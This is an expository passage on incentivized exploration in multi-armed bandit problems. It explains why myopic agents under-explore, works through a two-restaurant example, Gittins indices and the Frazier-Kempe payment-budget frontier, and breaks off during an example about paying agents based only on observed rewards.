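# Paying or Persuading a Short-Sighted Learner to Explore

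## Why a short-sighted learner stops exploring too soon

Incentivized exploration is a problem in both economics and computer science. One party wants to find out which of several options is best but depends on other people to try them, and each of those people would rather pick whatever already looks best. Much of the literature goes back to two papers from 2014. Peter Frazier and colleagues worked out what the first party can achieve by paying people to try options, and Kremer, Mansour and Perry, in *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"*, did the same for information alone.

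*Risky Business* (Concialdi, 2015) introduces the work of Frazier's group with the example of Amazon, which sells many similar cameras. Some have plenty of reviews, but most have few or none, and Amazon learns whether an obscure camera is any good only if somebody buys it. *Incentives encourage greater exploration, research finds* (Steele, 2015) describes the same problem in research funding, where agencies such as the US National Science Foundation want big ideas with long-term benefits, but researchers often go for small advances in popular fields. Some volunteers who count birds for science likewise spend all their time where they know they will see a lot of birds.

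### Terms

The party with the long horizon is the *principal*. The people who choose are *agents*, and in most models a new agent arrives each round, makes one choice, collects a reward and leaves. The options are called *arms*, after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", and choosing repeatedly among arms of unknown worth is the *multi-armed bandit* problem. *Exploration* means choosing an arm for the information it may provide, and *exploitation* means choosing the arm that looks best now.

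Nobody knows an arm's average reward at the start, but everybody starts with the same belief about how likely each possible value is. This belief is the *prior*, and the arm's expected reward under it is the *prior mean*. As results come in, people update the belief by Bayes' rule, and the expected reward under the updated belief is the *posterior mean*.

A *myopic* agent chooses the arm with the largest sum of posterior mean and payment. Han, Kempe and Qiang (2018), in *Incentivizing Exploration with Heterogeneous Value of Money*, write this sum as E[v] + c, where v is the arm's reward this round and c is the money offered for choosing it. Without payments, a myopic agent chooses the arm with the highest posterior mean. The agent interprets all the evidence correctly but puts no weight on later rounds, which is sensible for someone who won't take part in them.

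The principal does value later rounds. With a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, it counts a reward t rounds from now γᵗ times as much as a reward now. If γ = 0.9, a reward ten rounds away counts about a third as much. *OPT* is the expected discounted reward that the principal would collect if it could choose the arms itself.

Computer scientists more often leave out discounting and measure *regret*. Over T rounds, regret is T times the average reward of the best arm, minus the agents' expected total reward. If regret grows in proportion to T, the agents keep losing a fixed amount per round on average. A good bandit algorithm keeps regret to roughly the square root of T even in hard cases, so its average loss per round shrinks toward zero as T grows.

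### Two restaurants

A town has an old restaurant and a new one. The old one is worth 0.8 to a diner with probability 0.6, and 0.2 otherwise, so its prior mean is 0.56. The new one is worth 1 or 0 with equal probability, so its prior mean is 0.5. The two values are independent, all diners have the same tastes, and one visit reveals a restaurant's value exactly. Diners arrive one at a time, and each eats once and publishes the result.

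The first diner compares 0.56 with 0.5 and goes to the old restaurant. If it turns out to be worth 0.2, the second diner tries the new one (0.5 against 0.2), and every later diner knows both values and picks the better restaurant. If it turns out to be worth 0.8, the second diner stays with the old one (0.8 against 0.5), and so does everyone after that, because nobody learns anything about the new one. The table gives the outcome from the third diner on.

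| Old restaurant | New restaurant | Probability | Each later diner gets | Best available | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

So there is a 0.6 probability that nobody ever tries the new restaurant, and in half of those cases it is the better one. Every later diner therefore has an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

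A far-sighted principal would try the new restaurant in cases where a short-sighted learner would not. Suppose the old restaurant is known to be worth 0.8. The first diner sent to the new one loses 0.3 in expectation. Every later diner gains 0.2 if the new place is good, which is an expected gain of 0.1. Three later diners are enough to make up for the loss. With discounting, exploring is worthwhile for any discount factor γ above 0.75.

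A principal in full control from the first evening could do better still by starting at the new restaurant. If the first meal there is worth 1, the town stays, and if it is worth 0, the town goes to the old restaurant, which is better whatever its value. With γ = 0.9, this plan yields 0.5 from the first diner and an expected 0.78 from each later one, which makes OPT equal to 7.52. The myopic diners reach 7.00, only 7 percent less, because the old restaurant where they get stuck is decent. In *Exploration and Persuasion*, Slivkins (2021) uses an abstract example with the same structure and points out that the loss is worst when the untried arm has a large chance of being far better.

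### The proof for any two arms

The same failure can occur with other numbers and with noisy rewards. Suppose two arms have average rewards μ₁ and μ₂ between 0 and 1, drawn from any prior, correlated or not, and arm 1 has the higher prior mean by a gap Δ. If every agent sees the full history and always exploits, then with probability at least Δ nobody ever chooses arm 2.

*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) credits the proof to Mark Sellke. The proof uses a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value, given everything known so far, equals its present value.

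1. Let Z be the agents' current estimate of μ₁ − μ₂, given all results to date. Before the first round Z equals Δ. An agent chooses arm 2 only when Z is zero or negative.
2. Z is a martingale. News can push the estimate up or down, but people who expected the next piece of news to raise it on average would have raised it already.
3. Watch Z until the first round in which somebody is about to choose arm 2, or until T rounds have passed if nobody does. The optional stopping theorem covers any rule of this kind, one that looks only at the past and stops by a fixed date. It guarantees that the expected value of Z at the moment of stopping is still Δ.
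4. Split that expectation into two parts, according to whether anybody chose arm 2:

Δ = Pr[somebody does] × (average Z in those cases) + Pr[nobody does] × (average Z in the other cases)

When somebody chooses arm 2, Z is at most zero, so the first product cannot be positive. Otherwise Z is at most 1, because both rewards lie between 0 and 1. So Δ is at most Pr[nobody does] for every T.

For the restaurants, Δ is 0.56 − 0.5 = 0.06, so the theorem guarantees a failure probability of at least 0.06. (The loss per diner is also 0.06, but this is a coincidence.) The exact probability is 0.6, ten times the bound. After the first meal, the estimate Z becomes either 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3, with probability 0.6, or 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, with probability 0.4, which averages to 0.06. The bound is loose because step 4 of the proof replaces +0.3 with 1 and −0.3 with 0, since the proof has to cover every prior.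 With the true values, the equation is 0.06 = 0.3p − 0.3(1 − p), which gives p = 0.6. For independent arms without noise, we can find the failure probability without a martingale, because the town gets stuck exactly when arm 1 turns out to be worth at least the prior mean of arm 2.

### When the loss lasts

Ignoring arm 2 does harm only if arm 2 is better. If the old restaurant were certain to be worth 0.8 and the new one could never be worth more than 0.7, people would never try the new one, and that would do no harm.

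For independent arms Slivkins gives a condition under which regret does grow for ever. Pick a margin α so small that arm 1 has at most a Δ/2 chance of being worth 1 − 2α or more. The theorem makes the chance of total neglect at least Δ, so there remains a chance of at least Δ/2 that agents never try arm 2 and arm 1 is also worth less than 1 − 2α. Since nobody has tried arm 2, these events carry no news about it, and it keeps its original chance of being worth more than 1 − α. Whenever it is, every round loses at least α. Multiplying the pieces gives regret of at least

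T × α × (Δ/2) × Pr[μ₂ > 1 − α].

So arm 1 must not be too likely to be perfect, and arm 2 must have some chance of being nearly perfect. Any pair of independent priors meets both conditions if the priors have different means and spread some probability over the whole range from 0 to 1. In the town, α can be anything below 0.1, and the formula gives a loss of just under 0.0015 per diner, about a fortieth of the true 0.06. The formula gives a poor estimate of the loss, but it shows that the loss never stops.

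Short-sighted agents can still find the best arm if the arms' values are correlated. If everybody knew that two restaurants' values added up to a fixed number, a meal at one would also reveal the value of the other. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, found exactly when a learner can fail if it starts with some data, fits a model to past rewards and always plays the arm that is best under that model. It can fail only if the truth has a *decoy*, which is another possible state of the world where an inferior arm would be the best one and would pay exactly what it pays in reality. Suppose the old restaurant is worth 0.8 and the new one 1. A town where the old one is worth 0.8 and the new one 0 is a decoy, because no number of meals at the old restaurant can distinguish the two towns. If a decoy exists, the learner has a positive (possibly very small) probability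 of getting stuck on the inferior arm for ever. If none exists, almost any sensible algorithm finds the best arm, so the learner's success owes little to exploitation. Slivkins and colleagues conclude that failure is the common case for most structures of interest, and that the main exceptions involve agents who differ enough from one another.

### Luck, optimism and second visits

Real meals vary in quality, and this randomness gives agents another way to get stuck on the worse option. In the textbook case, each arm gives a random reward of 1 or 0, and the agents start with one sample of each. If the better arm's sample is 0 and the worse arm's is 1, the better arm's average stays at 0 while the worse arm's stays above 0, so nobody tries the better arm again.

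Adding initial reviews may only slowly reduce the chance that a short-sighted learner never returns to the better arm. Banihashem and colleagues show that this chance shrinks no faster than one over the square root of the number of initial reviews per arm, as long as the arms are too close in quality for those reviews to tell them apart. A hundred times as many reviews may therefore cut it only tenfold.

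Agents may also be biased, judging an arm somewhat better or worse than its average result, within a band that narrows as results accumulate. For any fixed setting of the band's width, failure still has a positive probability. Pessimism does not prevent failure, but if all agents are optimistic, the probability of failure falls exponentially as the band widens. A minority of strong optimists helps a lot, because they keep sampling the neglected arm and everyone else sees their results.

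A more obvious objection is that people eat out more than once, and it holds in the two-restaurant town. A diner who plans two meals and adds up their value expects 0.56 + 0.68 = 1.24 by starting at the old restaurant and 0.5 + 0.78 = 1.28 by starting at the new one, so that diner tries the new one unprompted.

The problem disappears because one meal reveals everything. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, study the noisy version, where each agent makes a short run of consecutive choices, each try has a small cost, and rewards are 1 or 0 at random. They prove that for any fixed length of run, agents still abandon the better arm with positive probability, and regret grows in proportion to time. The result holds whether agents care about the sum of their rewards, the best one or the worst one. After enough bad luck, an arm looks so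 poor that an agent doesn't expect a few rounds to make up for the cost of trying it again, and each new agent sees the same record.

### Information as a public good

The first visitor to the new restaurant produces information that everybody afterwards can use without using it up. Kremer and colleagues therefore treat information as a public good, which people tend to produce too little of. If the old restaurant is known to be worth 0.8, the first visitor to the new one bears the whole expected loss of 0.3 and gets none of the later benefit. So nobody tries it, even if twenty more diners are still to come and the visit would make the town as a whole 1.7 better off.

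Each agent here acts only once, so it has no stake in what it would learn by exploring. This is not quite the free riding found in older economic models of shared experimentation, where long-lived players watch one another's results and each holds back in the hope that the others will do the testing.

One of the two companies Kremer and colleagues have in mind is TripAdvisor, which ranks hotels and restaurants using its visitors' reviews. The ranking then influences where later visitors go. In 2013 figures, a property ranked first in its market got 11 percent more bookings a month than the one ranked second. A site that always published its most accurate current ranking would keep sending people to places it already had plenty of information about. Kremer and colleagues argue that a company funded by advertising wants many visitors, and therefore satisfied ones, so its aims come close to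 those of a benevolent planner. Most of the theory assumes this, though it may be generous to the company.

The navigation app Waze faces the problem more sharply, because it can compare routes only if somebody has recently driven them. According to Kremer and colleagues, its president and cofounder admitted that the app sometimes recommends a route because it has no information about it. The driver's trip then supplies the missing data for later drivers. Waze confirms on its help pages that it needs accurate data on all neighbouring roads, but it describes collecting this from whatever roads people drive and does not mention sending anybody to test one. If the app sent drivers on untested routes too often, they would stop trusting it, so it has to limit how many it uses to collect data for others.

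Waze can persuade drivers to try other roads because it has information about those roads that they lack. Diners who read every review already know what the principal knows, so the principal can't persuade them this way. To get one of them to try the new restaurant, it has to compensate them.

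## What a payment buys, from one choice to a whole budget

Suppose everybody knows that the old restaurant is worth 0.8, and nobody has tried the new one. The next diner expects 0.8 from the old restaurant and 0.5 from the new one, so offering the diner 0.3 to eat at the new one makes the two equally attractive. If the offer is smaller, the diner still chooses the old restaurant, and any amount above 0.3 is wasted.

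The same subtraction works for any number of arms. To get a myopic agent to choose arm i, the principal offers

payment for arm i = (highest posterior mean of any arm) − (posterior mean of arm i)

and nothing for the other arms. At exactly this price the agent is indifferent. Han and colleagues assume that agents break ties in the principal's favour, and a principal who doubts this can add a penny. The formula also assumes that agents value money and reward one for one, which the next section relaxes, and that the principal can see which arm the agent chose. In practice the payment might be a discount on a camera with few reviews, or a grant for a risky research project.

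The price depends only on posterior means, but whether it is worth paying depends on how much better the arm might turn out to be than its posterior mean.

### When one trial is worth its price

As the previous section showed, a visit to the new restaurant lowers expected reward by 0.3 that evening and raises it by 0.1 on every later one. At γ = 0.9 the later evenings have a total weight of 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9, so the later gains add up to 0.9, more than the 0.3 lost. For any discount factor γ the total weight is γ/(1 − γ). The gain equals the loss when this weight is 3, which gives the threshold of γ = 0.75.

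This calculation ignores the payment, and whether that is right depends on whose money it is. A town council might value 0.3 in a diner's pocket as much as 0.3 in its own budget. The payment is then only a transfer, and the only loss is the worse meal. A restaurant guide that profits from good meals but pays diners out of its own funds loses both the payment and the value of the better meal. If the guide counts payments as fully as rewards, it loses 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 on the trial and needs a γ above 6/7, or about 0.86.

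We can cover both cases, and everything in between, by giving payments a weight λ. Let R be the agents' expected total discounted reward and C the expected total discounted payment. The principal maximizes R − λC. The council has λ = 0 and the guide has λ = 1. At γ = 0.9, the trial is worthwhile for any λ below 2.

The payment and the lost reward are both 0.3 in this example, but they are different quantities. The lost reward is the expected shortfall in the diner's meal, which nobody gets back, while the payment is money the principal transfers to the diner. The diner ends up with 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 in expectation, exactly what the old restaurant offered, so the principal compensates the diner in full. The payment would be larger than the lost reward if the principal overpaid or if the diner cared less about money.

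Regret instead compares the meal with the restaurant that really is best, not the one that looked best. If the new restaurant is worth 1, the trial causes no regret, even though the principal paid 0.3 for it. If it is worth 0, the regret is 0.8, so the average is 0.4. An evening at the old restaurant causes an average regret of 0.1 (0.2 if the new one is better, otherwise none), and the difference between 0.4 and 0.1 is the lost reward of 0.3. A town that pays for the trial has an expected regret of 0.4 once and none afterwards, while a town that never tries the new restaurant adds an expected 0.1 every evening.

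### The Gittins index

The trial was simple because the alternative was certain. With two or more uncertain arms, the learner can try one and still try the others later, and the number of possible plans grows quickly. The statistician John Gittins found a way around this in the 1970s. In their tutorial *The Gittins Index*, Scully and Terenin (2025) describe the method's central idea as replacing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one.

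Take one arm by itself and suppose that the only alternative is a sure reward of m in every round, for ever. If m is low, it is better to start with the arm, perhaps switching to m later. If m is high enough, it is better to take m at once. The *Gittins index* of the arm is the value of m at which the two are equally good. (Scully and Terenin use a single lump sum as the alternative. Multiplying their index by 1 − γ turns it into a reward per round.)

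For the new restaurant, one visit yields 0.5 on average and reveals everything. After that the town gets 1 for ever if the restaurant is good, and m for ever if it is not. The index therefore solves

0.5 + γ/(1 − γ) × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × m) = m/(1 − γ),

which gives m = 1/(2 − γ). At γ = 0.9 this is 0.91, so the new restaurant is worth trying against any certain alternative up to 0.91 an evening, although its posterior mean is only 0.5. Setting m to 0.8 gives γ = 0.75, which confirms the threshold above. At γ = 0 the index is 0.5, the same as the posterior mean, because someone who doesn't care about the future has no use for the information.

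The main theorem applies when the arms are independent and each arm's state changes only when somebody chooses it. A policy is then optimal if and only if it always chooses an arm with the highest Gittins index. Each index depends only on its own arm, so choosing among a hundred restaurants takes a hundred separate index calculations instead of a comparison of every possible order of visits.

We can use this to check the plan behind OPT in the original example, where nobody has tried either restaurant. The same kind of equation gives the old restaurant an index of (0.56 − 0.08γ)/(1 − 0.4γ), which is 0.76 at γ = 0.9. The new restaurant's index is 0.91, so the town should start there. If the first meal there is worth 0, the new restaurant's index falls to 0 and the town moves to the old one. The new restaurant has the higher index for any γ above about 0.42, so even a moderately patient planner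 would start there.

The timing of the payment also matters, because exploration costs less before diners learn that the old restaurant is good. On the first evening the gap between the posterior means is only 0.56 − 0.5 = 0.06. A principal who pays the first diner 0.06 to start at the new restaurant gets all of OPT, 7.52, and never has to pay again. If the principal instead lets the first diner choose freely and makes sure the second tries the new restaurant, there is a 0.6 probability that the old restaurant has by then proved to be worth 0.8, which raises the price to 0.3. The expected discounted payment is then 0.16, almost three times as much, and the total reward is only 7.33.

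A planner who looks only one step ahead will sometimes choose the wrong arm. Scully and Terenin show this with an example in which a player has one open box containing 10 and can pay 1 to open either of two others. Box 1 contains 14 half the time, box 2 contains 18 one time in five, and each is otherwise empty. The player may open both but keeps the contents of only one box. If the player could open only one more box, box 1 would be better, with an expected improvement of 1 after the cost, against 0.6 for box 2. But box 2 has the higher index, 13 against 12, and opening it first is worth 11.4 on average, against 11.3 for opening box 1 first. If box 2 is empty, the player can still try box 1, whereas a player who finds 14 in box 1 stops there and gives up the chance of 18.

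Results that vary from visit to visit make exploration slower and less valuable. Bimpikis and Papanastasiou, in *Inducing Exploration in Service Platforms*, give the example of a provider with eight good reviews and two bad ones, next to a rival with one of each. If these reviews are all the evidence, the posterior means are 0.8 and 0.5, and the price of a trial is again 0.3. But one trial doesn't settle which provider is better. A good result raises the rival's mean to 2/3 and cuts the price of the next trial to 0.13, while a bad one lowers the mean to 1/3 and raises the price to 0.47. So bad luck makes further trials more expensive just when the rival may need them to recover.

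At γ = 0.9, the principal shouldn't pay for even the first trial here. The rival has one good and one bad review, so its quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Even if a single visit revealed that quality exactly, the rival's index would be only 0.76, and noisy visits can only lower it. The favourite's index is at least its posterior mean of 0.8. The price of a trial is the same as for the new restaurant, but the new restaurant had an even chance of being worth 1, while the rival is probably somewhere in the middle.

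As γ approaches 1, the planner becomes more patient, and an arm's index depends more on the highest average reward that is still plausible. For normally distributed rewards, *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (2019) proves that the index approaches a high quantile of the belief about the arm's average reward.

Scully and Terenin call the index's optimality theorem fragile, and it can fail if, for instance, the arms' values are correlated. The index can also be hard to calculate. An arm that yields 1 or 0 at random has infinitely many possible records of successes and failures, so researchers usually approximate its index. The theory of payments requires only that the optimal policy exists and that the principal can say which arm it would choose next.

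### The budget theorem

Bimpikis and Papanastasiou describe two extreme ways to use payments. The principal can pay nothing and let every agent exploit, or it can pay the full gap in every round where the arm with the highest Gittins index isn't the one that looks best. With the full payments, the agents follow the optimal policy and the total reward is OPT, but the payments may be large in total.

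*Incentivizing Exploration* (Frazier, Kempe and colleagues, 2014) works out the trade-off between these extremes, expressing both the budget and the reward as shares of OPT. The principal may spend up to b·OPT on payments, in expectation and discounted in the same way as rewards. (Han and colleagues justify the common discount factor by supposing that the whole process ends after each round with probability 1 − γ.) A pair (b, ρ) is *achievable* if, for every possible set of arms, a principal with this budget can secure a reward of at least ρ·OPT.

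The result is that the pair is achievable if

√b + √(1 − ρ) > √γ,

and not achievable if the left side is smaller than the right. Kempe's abstract for a later talk, UC San Diego's *David Kempe (Theory Seminar S15)* (2015), counts pairs exactly on the boundary as achievable too. For any budget b up to γ, solving for ρ gives the best share that the principal can guarantee:

ρ = 1 − (√γ − √b)².

| Budget (b), as a share of OPT | Guaranteed reward (ρ) at γ = 0.9 | Guaranteed reward (ρ) at γ = 0.99 |
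|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.01 | 28.0% | 19.9% |
| 0.1 | 60.0% | 53.9% |
| 0.25 | 79.9% | 75.5% |
| 0.5 | 94.2% | 91.7% |

Without payments, a principal is guaranteed only a share 1 − γ of OPT, which shrinks as the principal gets more patient. The first payments help most. At γ = 0.99, a budget of 1 percent of OPT raises the guaranteed share from 1 percent to almost 20 percent, while increasing the budget from 25 to 50 percent of OPT adds only about 16 points. To guarantee all of OPT, the principal needs a budget of γ·OPT, which is 99 percent of OPT at γ = 0.99.

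The theorem assumes that agents see the full history. If the principal can also control what they know, *any* positive budget is enough for nearly optimal results in a large enough population, according to *Recommendation Systems and Self Motivated Users* (2018).

### How the guarantee works

To reach the frontier, the principal chooses at random between the two extreme policies in every round. With probability p it offers nothing and the agent exploits. Otherwise, it pays the agent to choose the arm that an optimal policy would choose next. Frazier and colleagues call this a *time-expanded policy*. The optimal policy still takes all of its steps in the right order, but over more rounds.

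Agents exploiting in the unpaid rounds also produce results, which could change the optimal policy's choices. The principal therefore lets the policy use only an arm's first two results if paid agents have chosen that arm twice, and so on for other counts, so the policy behaves exactly as if it were running alone. For example, if paid agents chose an arm in rounds 1 and 6 and an unpaid agent chose it in round 3, the policy uses the results from rounds 1 and 3.

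The proof has five steps, which Han and colleagues restate for a more general model. It is quite short when every agent values a unit of payment as much as a unit of reward.

1. *The payments cancel out.* In some round, let x be the highest posterior mean and y the posterior mean of the optimal policy's arm. An unpaid round yields x. A paid round yields y and costs x − y, which the principal weights by λ. The average is

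   p·x + (1 − p)·[y − λ(x − y)] = y + (x − y)·[p − λ(1 − p)].

If the principal sets p = λ/(1 + λ), the last bracket is zero and only y remains. The extra reward from the unpaid rounds exactly covers the cost of the paid ones for any x. When λ = 1, p = 1/2. In the town where the old restaurant is worth 0.8, an unpaid evening then yields 0.8 and a paid one yields 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so the average is 0.5, the new restaurant's posterior mean.

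2. *Waiting costs nothing on average.* While the optimal policy waits for its next paid round, unpaid agents may learn more about the arm it is about to choose. The news can raise or lower y, but y is a martingale, so its average stays the same. Every round of waiting is thus worth, on average, as much as the step that the policy is waiting to take.

3. *A slow policy is like an impatient one.* Each step of the optimal policy counts once in every round up to and including the one in which somebody takes it. The discounted number of these rounds is 1 + pγ + (pγ)² + …, which equals 1/(1 − pγ). The random delay before the next step has the same average effect as one round at a lower discount factor,

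   η = (1 − p)γ/(1 − pγ).

So R − λC equals 1/(1 − pγ) times what the policy would earn by itself with discount factor η. The principal should therefore use the policy that is optimal for η, which explores less than the one that is optimal for γ.

4. *Impatience has a limited cost.* Frazier and colleagues proved that for any set of arms and any η smaller than γ,

   OPT_η ≥ ((1 − γ)/(1 − η))² × OPT_γ.

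   The formula for η makes (1 − γ)/(1 − η) equal to 1 − pγ. Combining this with the previous step gives (1 − pγ)²/(1 − pγ), which is 1 − pγ. With p = λ/(1 + λ), the principal therefore has

   R − λC ≥ (1 − γλ/(1 + λ)) × OPT_γ.

5. *The budget determines λ.* If paying in every round costs less than b·OPT, the principal does so and gets the whole of OPT. Otherwise p = 0 exceeds the budget, and as p approaches 1 the payments vanish, so for some p in between they use up the budget exactly. (If the payments jump past the budget at some p, the principal can randomize between two policies on either side.) Then C = b·OPT, and moving λC to the other side gives

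   R ≥ (1 − γλ/(1 + λ) + λb) × OPT_γ.

The λ that satisfies the budget depends on the arms, so only the expression's minimum over λ holds in every case. The minimum is at λ = √(γ/b) − 1, where the expression equals 1 − (√γ − √b)², the formula for ρ above.

We can check the first three steps on the town with the known old restaurant. With γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and p = 1/2, the effective discount factor η is 0.82, which gives the new restaurant an index of 0.85. This is still above the old restaurant's 0.8, so the impatient policy tries the new one. On its own, this policy earns an expected 0.5 from the first diner and 0.9 a round after that, for a discounted total of 4.55. Dividing by 1 − pγ = 0.55 gives 8.27.

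If the principal tosses a coin every evening until somebody tries the new restaurant, direct calculation also gives 8.27. Paying the first diner at once gives 8.30 after subtracting the payment, and full control would give 8.60. The guarantee in step 4 is only 0.55 × 8.60 = 4.73, so nearly all the slack comes from the inequality about impatience.

That inequality can be very weak. If γ = 0.99 and η = 0.9, OPT_η may be as little as 1 percent of OPT_γ. A factor of ten comes from discounting alone, because a constant reward of 1 per round is worth 100 at a discount factor of 0.99 and 10 at 0.9. The other factor of ten comes from exploring less, or from finding things with less time left to enjoy them. In the two-restaurant town, where nobody has tried either place, lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces OPT from 7.52 to 1.28, or 17 percent of its original value, compared with a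 lower bound of 4 percent.

### Diamonds in the rough

Frazier and colleagues also showed that no payment policy can beat this guarantee in every case. Their example has one safe arm and an endless supply of long shots, which they call *diamonds in the rough*.

A hypothetical town has one dependable restaurant, worth 1 every evening, and an unlimited number of untried ones. Each untried restaurant has a 1 in M chance of being worth B × M every evening and is otherwise worth nothing, so its prior mean is B. M is extremely large, so almost every trial fails. If B is below 1, myopic diners always go to the dependable restaurant.

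A principal in full control keeps trying new places until it finds a wonderful one. Each trial succeeds with probability 1/M and then yields B × M for ever, so its expected long-run value is B/(1 − γ). Success is so rare that the search usually outlasts any period the principal cares about. OPT is therefore the value of one trial per evening for ever, which is B/(1 − γ)². The square in step 4 arises because one factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the evenings of searching and the other from the evenings of enjoying a find. Replacing γ with η changes both factors, so in this town OPT_η is exactly ((1 − γ)/(1 − η))² times OPT_γ, and the inequality can't be improved.

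Now suppose that the principal has to pay. Every trial costs 1 − B, and a failed one gives no information about the next restaurant, so the price never falls. After subtracting the weighted payment, a trial is worth B/(1 − γ) − λ(1 − B), and an unpaid evening is worth 1. The worst town is one where B makes the two equal, so that

B = (1 + λ)(1 − γ)/(1 + λ(1 − γ)).

Payments gain the principal nothing in this town. Whether it pays always, never or sometimes, R − λC is 1 per evening, or 1/(1 − γ) in total. Dividing that total by OPT gives (1 − γ)/B, which simplifies to 1 − γλ/(1 + λ), exactly the share that time-expanded policies guarantee. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, B is 2/11, or about 0.18. A trial has an expected long-run value of 1.82 and costs 0.82 in payments, leaving 1. The principal ends up with 10, which is 55 percent of the 18.2 it would get with full control.

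The same towns show that time-expanded policies give the best possible guarantee for a principal with a budget. For every λ there is a town in which a principal with budget b·OPT can't get R above (1 − γλ/(1 + λ) + λb) × OPT. No guarantee can be higher than the lowest of these limits, which is the ρ that time-expanded policies achieve.

### Why ordinary cases are often cheaper

Bimpikis and Papanastasiou point out that the theorem is a worst-case result, and that a principal may do better when the rewards have a more specific form. In the restaurant example, paying the first diner 0.06, or 0.8 percent of OPT, is enough for the town to get all of OPT, while the theorem guarantees only 26 percent for the same budget. With no payments, the town still gets 93 percent of OPT, against a guarantee of 10 percent.

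This gap has two causes. First, the town has only one untried restaurant, so the principal pays only once, whereas in the worst case it pays for trial after trial, each starting from nothing. Second, no meal is worth more than 1, so diners who already have a restaurant worth 0.8 get at least 80 percent of the best possible reward however little they explore, even with a thousand untried restaurants. More generally, if no arm can be more than J times as good as one everybody already knows, exploiting secures at least 1/J of OPT. The guarantee can therefore be as bad as 1 percent only if an untried arm has some chance of being at least a hundred times as good as the safe one. Restaurants don't vary that much, but research projects and new companies might.

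A principal facing real diamonds in the rough is also usually better off than the table suggests, because the worst case changes with the budget. With no budget, the worst town is one where the untried restaurants look almost as good as the dependable one, with B just below 1. A trial costs almost nothing there, so a tiny budget would secure nearly all of OPT. At γ = 0.99, the worst town has a B of about 0.09 for a budget of 1 percent and about 0.03 for a budget of 10 percent. The frontier combines the worst cases of many different towns, and no single town has to be this bad at every budget.

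*Incentivising Exploration and Recommendations for Contextual Bandits with Payments* (2020) studies a model in which agents have different characteristics that affect which arm is best for them. Total payments under its algorithm grow more slowly than the number of agents, so the average payment per agent shrinks toward zero. On real datasets, a platform that paid nothing and let everybody exploit did well, though the payment algorithm consistently had lower regret on some synthetic problems. Exploitation may have done well partly because the agents varied, since people who choose different arms for their own reasons explore without meaning to. This free exploration doesn't happen when everybody has the same tastes.

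## Paying agents who differ, or whose reports are unreliable

The price formula in the previous section assumes that agents value money and reward one for one, share the same tastes and prior, and report their rewards honestly. Researchers have relaxed these assumptions one at a time, and payments usually still work, though often at a higher price or under extra conditions.

### Agents who value money differently

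A payment of 0.3 may be enough to get a student to try the new restaurant but too little for a banker. Han and colleagues give each agent a *conversion ratio* r, so that a payment of c is worth r × c to that agent. To close a gap of 0.3, the principal has to pay 0.15 to a diner with r = 2 and 0.6 to one with r = 0.5. The principal knows how r is distributed in the population and may also get a signal about each arriving agent, such as past purchases.

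Each extra unit of money may also be worth less to an agent as the amount rises, but Han and colleagues show that the principal does worst when value is proportional to the amount. This is because multiplying all the rewards in a problem by a huge constant makes the payments huge too, so only the value of an extra unit on top of a very large sum matters.

With identical agents, the payments in a time-expanded policy cancel out when the share of agents left to exploit equals λ times the expected payment, measured in units of the gap between the two arms. With varied agents the same balance has to hold, but the principal can leave some kinds of agent to exploit more often than others. Let

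- p_s be the probability of signal s,
- q_s be the share of agents with signal s whom the principal leaves to exploit, and
- F_s⁻¹(q_s) be the conversion ratio that a share q_s of those agents fall below.

If the principal offers the gap divided by F_s⁻¹(q_s), exactly the agents below that ratio turn the offer down. The principal then solves

minimize Σ p_s q_s, subject to Σ p_s q_s ≥ λ Σ p_s (1 − q_s)/F_s⁻¹(q_s).

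If p* is the smallest possible total, the principal can secure a share 1 − γp* of OPT after subtracting the weighted payments. For some town full of diamonds in the rough, no policy does better. The solution depends only on the agents and the signals, so the principal can work it out before knowing anything about the arms. The proof of optimality needs (1 − q)/F_s⁻¹(q) to be convex in q, and it is an open question whether these policies are still the best without that condition.

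Suppose r is spread evenly between 0 and 2, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. A principal with no signal needs q ≥ (1 − q)/(2q), so the smallest q is one half. It offers the ordinary price of 0.3 every evening, diners with r above 1 accept, and the rest go to the old restaurant. Because diners differ, no coin toss is needed, and the guarantee is 55 percent of OPT, the same as with identical diners. A principal who sees each diner's r exactly should pay only those with r above about 0.85, and pay each of them just enough to accept, which is 0.35 at the threshold and 0.15 at r = 2. Only 43 percent of diners then exploit, and the guarantee rises to 62 percent.

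Some agents may not respond to money at all. If half the diners ignored it and the others had r = 1, the guarantee would still be 55 percent, because the principal would leave half of the evenings unpaid anyway. If four in five ignored it, exploration would be so slow that the guarantee would drop to 28 percent.

Better information about agents never lowers the guarantee. Han and colleagues compare a signal with a *garbled* version of it, which could be produced by adding noise to the original. They take the best policy under the garbled signal and build one for the original signal that leaves the same overall share of agents to exploit. By the convexity condition, the new policy costs no more. But the principal's gain can come at the agents' expense. Without information, a diner with r = 2 who accepts 0.3 gets 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. With full information, the same diner is paid 0.15 and ends up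 with 0.8, no better off than at the old restaurant.

### When the principal sees rewards but not choices

A funding agency may see a scientific result without knowing whether it came from an ambitious plan or from luck, so it can base payments only on the result. Han and colleagues prove that, under this restriction, sometimes no payment is large enough to induce exploration.

We can put their example in terms of restaurants. Two familiar restaurants each serve either a wonderful meal, worth 1, or a bad one, worth 0, at random each evening. The chance of a wonderful meal is 51 percent at one and 49 percent at the other. A third restaurant, which is new, is either always wonderful or always bad, with equal odds, so a patient principal wants somebody to try it.

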